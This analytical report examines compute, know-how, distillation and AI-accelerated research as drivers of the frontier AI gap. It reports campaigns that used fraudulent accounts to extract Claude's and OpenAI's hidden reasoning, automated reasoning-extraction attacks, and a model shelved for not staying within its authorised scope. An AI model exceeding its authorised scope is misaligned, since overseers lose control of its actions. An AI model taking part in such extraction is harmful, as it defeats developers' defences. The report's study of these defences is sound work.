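| Shared progress over the whole period (7.5×) | 0.69 | 67% |
| Growth of compute at the frontier (5,000×) | 2.92 | 95% |
| From the least to the most efficient developers (61×) | 1.41 | 80% |
| From a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency to one at the 90th (41×) | 1.27 | 78% |

The last row compares models after removing the effects of compute, date and developer. Even a company with a good recipe therefore produces some models that use compute far better than others.

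The top-scoring model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they base their claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier on these figures. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explains 14%, shared progress explains about 7%, and the other 47% is specific to individual models.

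### Why know-how matters more for small models

In the equation, a 61-fold advantage in efficiency has the same effect at any scale, but it matters less at the frontier because models there differ from the rest much more in compute. A small developer with a budget of 10²² FLOP and efficiency like that of Microsoft or Nvidia, the two highest in the study, would do as well as if it had about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly the budget of Llama 2 70B. That is a large saving for a company that wants a cheap model. On the study's figures, though, GPT-4.5 used more than 6,000 times the developer's actual compute budget.

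Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could reach 15% on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that score early in the period with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with about a fiftieth of that. Shared progress and the difference between the two developers contributed about equally to the reduction in compute.

Some of the benefit attributed to this know-how came from compute used to train other models. Minitron's training compute was enough for only about 100 billion tokens at its size. It needed no more because Nvidia made it by trimming a much larger model and distilling the original into what was left. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models. Mertens and colleagues count help from such teacher models as part of a developer's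 "secret sauce", so the 61-fold difference exaggerates what a company could achieve with methods alone.

Small runs also take little compute to repeat, so developers have more chances to tune them. The study found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

### How firm the frontier result is

The figure of 80–90% depends on compute estimates that outsiders cannot check. For 16 models, mostly large closed ones, Mertens and colleagues used guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would cost about $7.5 billion, assuming $2 an hour for an H100 chip and 30% use of its capacity. Yet Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research compute in 2024, of which only about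 $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

At the same prices, $500 million buys about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 320 times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B, rather than 5,000 times. Compute would then have added about 2.0 to the log-odds between the two models instead of 2.9. That would still be most of the total improvement of 2.5.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models and again found that compute mattered most. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute they put at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 6ND rule gives that figure only if N includes all 671 billion parameters, when it should include only the active ones. With that error corrected, V3 took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Fourfold compute would add about 0.5 to the log-odds, but the two models' scores differ by 1.8, so better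 methods explain most of the improvement. The repeat analysis is therefore poor support for the main finding. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

The estimate of β also depends on which models are included. In a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' 122 models, each tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47. The next table uses the study's compute figures and applies both sets of estimates to the improvement from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 85%.

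| Source of the change in log-odds | Estimates from all 809 models | Estimates from the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| The individual models | −1.3 | −0.7 |

In the estimates from larger models, shared and private methods together added 1.5, almost as much as compute. But the estimated slope of 0.47 may well be too low, because random errors in the compute figures flatten it, and those errors are probably worst for large closed models.

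The study's estimates are also least precise for the companies whose secrets matter most. It estimates that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as small developers, but the range within one standard error is from 1.4 to nearly 80 times.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. The omission favours compute as an explanation. When they put the ten back, frontier progress depended less on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it requires much more computation per answer. On the MMLU-Pro scale that would add 0.79, more than all the shared progress in the study by Mertens and colleagues, whose data end in March 2025 and include almost none of this gain. Know-how also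 counted for slightly more on a mathematics test, where shared progress was worth 11 times the compute instead of 7.5.

Two other gaps in the data make know-how look more important than it is. The 6ND rule does not count reinforcement learning, so a developer that does a lot of it seems to get more out of its compute than it really does. The error would be small for DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning took little compute, but it grows as developers devote more compute to this stage. The rule also leaves out experiments, so if a company finds a better recipe by testing ten times as many ideas as its rivals, the regression counts the gain as know-how even though the search required compute.

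Compute was probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier between 2023 and early 2025. The data are too weak to put its share at 80–90%.

### What leaders and followers spend

The growth of the frontier over two years also differs from one company's lead over another, because a follower does not face a rival with 5,000 times its compute. If a leader has ten times the compute and uses it three times as efficiently, compute accounts for about two thirds of its lead, measured in log-odds, and know-how accounts for the rest.

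Two followers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, disclosed what they spent on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending went into the final training runs of released models.

| | OpenAI | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
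| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Final training runs | About $480 million | About $27 million | About $32 million |
| Experiments and other research | About $4.5 billion | About $189 million | About $109 million |

OpenAI spent 14 times as much as the other two combined. Zhipu's total is somewhat understated because it excludes hardware the company owns.

The leaders' budgets have since grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. MiniMax (2026) reports spending $297 million on all its research and development in the first half of the year, 2.4 times as much as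 a year earlier. Zhipu's research spending rose 37% to 2.1 billion yuan (about $310 million), according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the American totals include the cost of serving customers and the Chinese ones include salaries, but the difference is still very large. MiniMax held $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to pay for about 12 days of Anthropic's compute at the following quarter's rate of spending. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If OpenAI could use them all at once, they would take less than two hours to supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used.

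OpenAI spent about 18 times as much as Zhipu on final training runs. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a company with equally good methods and an eighteenth of the compute should be about 15 months behind. CAISI put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only six months behind. The calculation is rough, because the budgets are older than the model and leaders divide their training money among several models. But it suggests that Zhipu found some way to make up for much of its shortage of compute.

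### Inventing methods and copying them

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up. Any method that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so the follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader.

A company short of chips could try to catch up by inventing better methods. It has a strong reason to look for savings, as DeepSeek did with its compressed attention memory and GRPO algorithm. It can also take more risks, because a failed idea wastes a much smaller training run. But the leaders can run many more of the experiments that invention requires, and they can pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is about half as much after allowing for the cost of living. It also notes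 that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It therefore expects followers to invent no faster than leaders, and probably more slowly.

Copying seems to help followers more, since they have more to copy. Leaders also copy followers, most easily when the follower has published a technical report, and they copy each other. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, which would make it much quicker than DeepSeek. Researchers also move from large laboratories to newcomers, and from universities to large laboratories.

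A follower that learned a rival's whole method on the day of a release would still have to train a new model. Epoch AI assumes this takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving. In practice, the follower learns only part of the method and has to find the rest by experiment. The academic team that imitated DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 knew the broad design, but its program scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where the original scored 90%.

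MiniMax spent more than three dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final training runs, and Zhipu spent about seven. If copying were easy, followers could skip most of this research and put their money into final runs. MiniMax did devote a larger share of its compute spending to final runs than OpenAI, but this may have little to do with copying. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute to one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, final runs' share of spending falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because they could not remove the research behind those models from the total.

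These figures do not measure how much of the experimenting was necessary. Zhipu may have run many of its experiments to find new methods, and a company that only copied existing methods could have skipped those experiments. Three companies are also too few to establish a pattern, and the estimates for each have wide margins of error.

Epoch AI concluded that followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference, though it did not rule out that they could. It thought training on the leaders' outputs was the only approach that clearly favoured followers, and guessed that this could cut the compute they need several-fold.

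### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods favour the leader even when everyone knows them, because they save proportionally more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a gain of about 350 times.

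A little algebra shows why the gain grows. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can reduce falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. The compute-equivalent gain is then

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If a were 0.075 and b were 0.1, the gain would grow 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A company with ten times its rival's compute would have had a reducible loss 16% lower when both used the old method. Once both adopted the new one, its loss would be 21% lower. The ratio of their compute would stay the same, but the richer company would get more for it.

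A developer that kept its training runs small would have missed much of the past decade's algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the total efficiency gain since 2012 at about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for a run fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with the usual estimate of 8 months, and that almost all of this gain came from the Transformer.

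The large totals are sensitive to small errors in the measured exponents because the extrapolation is so long. An abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for a 2026 conference gave the total as 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the later version.

Efficiency gains measured against an LSTM also reveal little about the present gap between companies, because followers already use Transformers. A mixture-of-experts model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM seems to grow by 63% a year, simply because developers keep training larger models, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold. A leader's secret widens the gap in this way only if it is a new method whose benefit grows with scale.

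A follower would have difficulty finding such a method on its own. Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to discover and confirm.

Few known methods help large models more than small ones. The changes to the Transformer between 2017 and 2023 helped both about equally in the experiments, as did the choice of optimiser. In the Stanford tests, the advantage of optimisers like Muon shrank as models grew. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more valuable over time, as it would if newer methods favoured large runs. The gain from ten times the compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

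## 2026: learning from the outputs of closed models

A company that sells access to its model also gives rivals outputs they can use for distillation. With millions of Claude's replies, another company can train its own model to behave similarly without learning how Anthropic trained Claude. By 2026, American companies and officials were arguing that distillation was a large part of how Chinese laboratories kept up with so few chips.

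Worked reasoning is the most valuable output. The answer to a mathematics problem gives the student model only the result, while the working shows each step, including mistakes and how the teacher caught them. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI tested how much this matters by training two copies of one student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other received what customers see, which is the final answers, the use of tools and a summary of the reasoning.

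Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after fine-tuning, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on security tests. But OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish account of the study, reports that further training mostly erased the advantage. The copy stayed ahead only with the most computation OpenAI tested, and fell behind with less. A follower that does plenty of its own training may therefore lose less from hidden reasoning than the first result suggests.

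### Probabilities and text

Distillation originally meant training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities for the next token. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A developer that has only the teacher's text reduces −log q(w) instead, where w is the token the teacher actually wrote.

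Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 60% to "so" as the next word, 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "but". A student trained on the probabilities gets all three numbers at once, while one trained on the text gets a single word and would need many continuations of the same passage to tell the 30% from the 10%. On average both methods push the student in the same direction, so training on text works but requires more data.

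Getting the teacher's full probabilities generally requires its weights, which Meta had when it used Spark to train Glimmer. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed models' interfaces do not expose enough for this. A company that wants to learn from Claude or GPT has to fine-tune on the text they generate. Lambert would rather call that synthetic data, but most people now use "distillation" for both methods.

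### What R1's outputs did for smaller models

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well training on a model's text output can work. It fine-tuned other companies' open-weight models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples were about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI classes this as training on full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares R1 with four of the fine-tuned models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

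| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model reached only 50% on AIME, even after the ByteDance and Tsinghua team improved the method, while fine-tuning on R1's examples reached 73%. By the 6ND rule, training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. This excludes the compute Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen2.5, but a follower needs a base model whichever training method it uses.

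How much of R1's performance the smaller students kept depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH-500 and 70% as high on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, its margin over guessing is about half of R1's, and the smallest student's is only a fifth of R1's.

Epoch AI converts these results into savings in pre-training compute, which are several-fold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on the mathematics problems. Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious because it suggests that the estimate depends mostly on the choice of test. A company trying to catch up cares about how much compute it saves while keeping about 95% of the teacher's performance across many subjects.

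There is little evidence on how much distillation saves. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 with about a sixth of the training tokens. Ai2 used other models' outputs in its post-training but also made many other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Neither the reduction in tokens nor the reduction in parameters translates directly into compute savings.

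On this basis, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a threefold reduction equals nearly six months of growth, which is about the whole lag of the best open-weight models in 2026.

A saving of this size would also be consistent with Zhipu's measured lag. Zhipu's budget for final training runs implied a lag of about 15 months, but CAISI measured six. Making up the other nine months takes about 5.6 times as much effective compute. Distillation could account for much of that, but so could published methods or Zhipu's own research, and the calculation doesn't show how much each contributed.

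### What a student does not learn

Small student models have a narrower range of abilities than their teachers. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range, and OpenAI's mini models are worse at recalling facts than its larger ones. Developers may also collect training examples that resemble a few well-known tests, which would make the student's scores overstate its abilities. In 2023, Berkeley researchers who trained models to imitate ChatGPT found that the models improved little on skills the copied answers did not cover.

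Training on another model's outputs can't replace reinforcement learning either, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and Lambert points out that a rival model's attempts can't be used instead. A developer that has collected a million of Claude's solutions must still build practice tasks, set up the machines to run them and pay for the training.

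Choosing a teacher model is difficult. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often an unexpected, smaller model. Researchers have also seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse.

A student model can occasionally outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic owned both models and could use its newest unreleased versions as teachers, which an outsider cannot do.

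### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning around the time of R1's release. DeepSeek later said that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI told the US Congress about activity suggesting that DeepSeek was trying to distil leading American models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such use would have broken Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The last column of the table uses Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

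| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted | Tokens, at Lambert's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 34–85 billion |
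| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools | 130–325 billion |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it was collecting data for. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which it has not published. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It said the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but counts of accounts and exchanges cannot establish that.

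After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the US government also accused it of distillation. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X in July that Moonshot had built a special platform for distilling American models and had copied Claude Fable 5, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had made its own progress, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

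Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to K3's technical innovations. The timing also casts doubt on Kratsios's claim, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

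OpenAI made a similar claim on 30 September. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, it reported that it had stopped an attempt, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 users, with up to 16,000 requests of one type on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but was not sure that they all belonged together. Business Today says the data may have helped to train K3, but most of it would have come too late, because Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, before the busiest days.

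In October Anthropic accused Zhipu of distilling Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Published papers are firmer evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, though the training they describe is on a far smaller scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models.

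Similar wording is weaker evidence that one model trained on another's outputs. Some analysts compare the phrases that different models overuse to infer which model learned from which. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

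OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation through their terms of service, but it is not illegal in itself. The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether breaching those terms also amounts to theft. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

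### How much the data could matter

Lambert thought the effect of the February campaigns was very mixed. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model and were probably the work of a small team. They amount to about a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used for the Qwen students, and some were only used to grade answers. But he estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, and thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

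He still doubted that it was a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. In his view, the main attraction for a company short of chips is that a rival's model does computing for it. A laboratory could generate its own examples, but that would tie up chips it needs for research. A former Alibaba engineer described the same advantage to Reuters, saying that a team asks the American model a hard question once, then keeps the answer and trains on it as often as it likes.

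Distillation probably helps most at the start of work in a new area. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A follower could collect a first set of solutions from their models, fine-tune on them and have a model good enough to begin reinforcement learning. As developers do more of their training after that point, the copied examples contribute less to the result. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the same position and argues that losing access to closed models would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories.

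Some American officials disagree. One told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them offered a measurement, and Epoch AI's several-fold guess is consistent with either view.

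### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since o1, and Google later stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. In 2026 the companies went further.

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Its defences focus on Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on moving that reasoning between accounts and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, as well as bans, usage limits and charges for persistent offenders. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

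These measures also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some developers had to change their software and that Anthropic now charges for certain blocked requests. Clubic adds that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

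A 90% cut may not be enough. It would reduce the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February to 1.6 million, twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its Qwen student models. A 99% cut would leave 160,000. These figures concern reasoning, and a distiller can still learn something from final answers and summaries.

If one company defends against distillation, distillers can switch to another company's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to distilling GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. The models allegedly trained this way were Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Nobody has published technical evidence for this.

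OpenAI then strengthened its own defences in GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54% of attempts against the original GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2% against the new model. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

A company could also restrict access to its best model or keep it off the market. Lambert expects no leading laboratory to withdraw its API soon, because too many customers build on it. Even if all of them did, followers could still distil the best open-weight models, though this would only help them catch up with other followers.

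### Telling distillation apart from a shortage of chips

If distillation explains why the lag is short, the lag should grow once followers lose access to closed models' reasoning, even if they have as much compute as before. If distillation provides a threefold saving, the lag could eventually grow by nearly six months. If Lambert is right, the change would be hard to see. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for the laboratories that rely on distillation.

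It is too early to tell how a follower manages without access. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro two weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so that model provides little evidence. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek, and suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. But the United States was also restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips at the time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for that reason. If there is a nine-month lag in 2027, it will be unclear whether hidden reasoning or the chip restrictions caused it.

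Comparing Chinese companies might help, since the same export rules apply to all of them. Interconnected predicts that losing access would hurt independent laboratories such as Moonshot most, and large technology companies less because they have their own data, such as ByteDance's video. But the large companies may also have more chips, so researchers would need to know each company's compute as well as its results.

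Comparing the lag across different kinds of task could be more revealing. Lambert notes that a follower can learn mathematics from many models, while in February 2026 Claude was unusually good at the agent work whose outputs Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought. If the lag grew in agent work but not in mathematics, that would point towards distillation. But training agents also takes a lot of computation, so a shortage of chips could produce some of the same pattern.

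## Late 2026: how closed methods could still widen the gap

By late 2026 the leading laboratories had kept most of their methods secret for more than three years, yet the best open-weight models were only about six months behind. A leading laboratory could still widen the gap by using its own models to speed up its research and by keeping its best models off the market. Followers could also run short of data and chips, which published research does not provide.

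### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Suppose that a leader is four months ahead of a follower, and that its AI systems then make its research 1.3 times as fast as the follower's. Over the next year the follower makes 12 months of progress at the old pace and the leader makes 15.6, so the leader's advantage grows from 4 months of progress to 7.6. The follower would need 7.6 months to cover that distance. The leader covered it in 7.6/1.3, or 5.8 months, so the backward-looking lag is nearly six months. For a starting lag of L months and a leader r times as fast as the follower, the backward-looking lag after T months is:

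lag = T − (T − L)/r

The formula applies once T is at least L. Until then, the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up, so the lag stays at L. In this example, someone tracking the lag would see no change for the first four months.

| Leader's speed relative to the follower | Backward-looking lag after one year | Backward-looking lag after two years | Time the follower would then need to reach the leader's position |
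|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 4.7 months | 5.8 months | 6.4 months |
| 1.3× | 5.8 months | 8.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 2× | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |

These figures assume the follower never gets the faster tools. If it gets equally good ones four months after the leader, it stays four months behind. The difference in capability still grows by about 30%, because both companies are improving faster.

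The leading companies sell many of these tools. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, makes 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. Anthropic bans commercial use in China, but Chinese companies can use open-weight programming models. Faster research therefore lengthens the lag mainly when a leader keeps better tools for itself or has more chips to run them on.

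It is hard to tell how much AI has already sped up the leading developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of a published paper. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and it also reports from its own work that Claude now writes about 80% of the company's code. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

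Neither percentage is a measure of speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If Claude's 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that work ten times as fast as people, the work as a whole would go 1/(0.74 + 0.026) = 1.31 times as fast. Even if Claude did it instantly, the figure would be only 1.35. The true figure could be lower, because Claude may be leading projects that nobody would otherwise have started, or higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude writes more code.

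The speed-up could also reinforce itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loops through which better AI leads to more research, which in turn leads to better AI. The strength of a loop depends on the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

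With invented numbers, suppose a 10% better model produces 5% more research, and 10% more research produces an 8% better model. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and the total levels off at about 17%. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also think it possible that AI could improve at AI-research benchmarks without improving at broader, economically valuable tasks. A leading developer whose AI improved this way could pull far ahead on its own tests while offering customers little more than its rivals do.

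*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar threshold, which depends on the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. It finds that a developer can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress can also happen below it. A jump from 1% to 26% in six months therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. Followers can eventually make up the limited advantage a leader gains below the threshold, but a company that crossed it a few months before its rivals could be a long way ahead by the time they crossed too.

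### Models that the public never gets

Estimates of the gap based on public releases leave out the models that laboratories keep to themselves, and in 2026 the leading companies withheld more. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full computer-security abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The generally available version refuses advanced security requests. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

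When a leader starts to hold models back, the public lag can shrink even though followers are as far behind as before. Suppose that a follower is six months behind and both companies release their models as soon as they are ready. The leader then starts holding each new model for four months before release. Because the follower keeps improving during the delay, the public lag drops to two months, while the lag between the laboratories is still six. Someone who saw only public scores would conclude that the follower was catching up fast.

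Holding a model back can also slow followers down, as OpenAI's silence about its reasoning models before o1 seems to have done. Followers can't test an unreleased model or train on its outputs, and they may not know that anyone has solved the problem. The leader can still use the model in its own research. If models become good enough at research, a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

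However, a company that withholds its best model loses sales to rivals that don't. Leading developers need customers and investors to pay for compute that costs tens of billions of dollars a year. They could keep their strongest models and sell weaker ones, but only while the weaker ones can compete. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Rivals can also sometimes learn what a restricted model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and reported one of its largest jumps in security skills, so rivals knew roughly what Anthropic had achieved. Limits on Astra's security functions do not distort comparisons in mathematics or office work.

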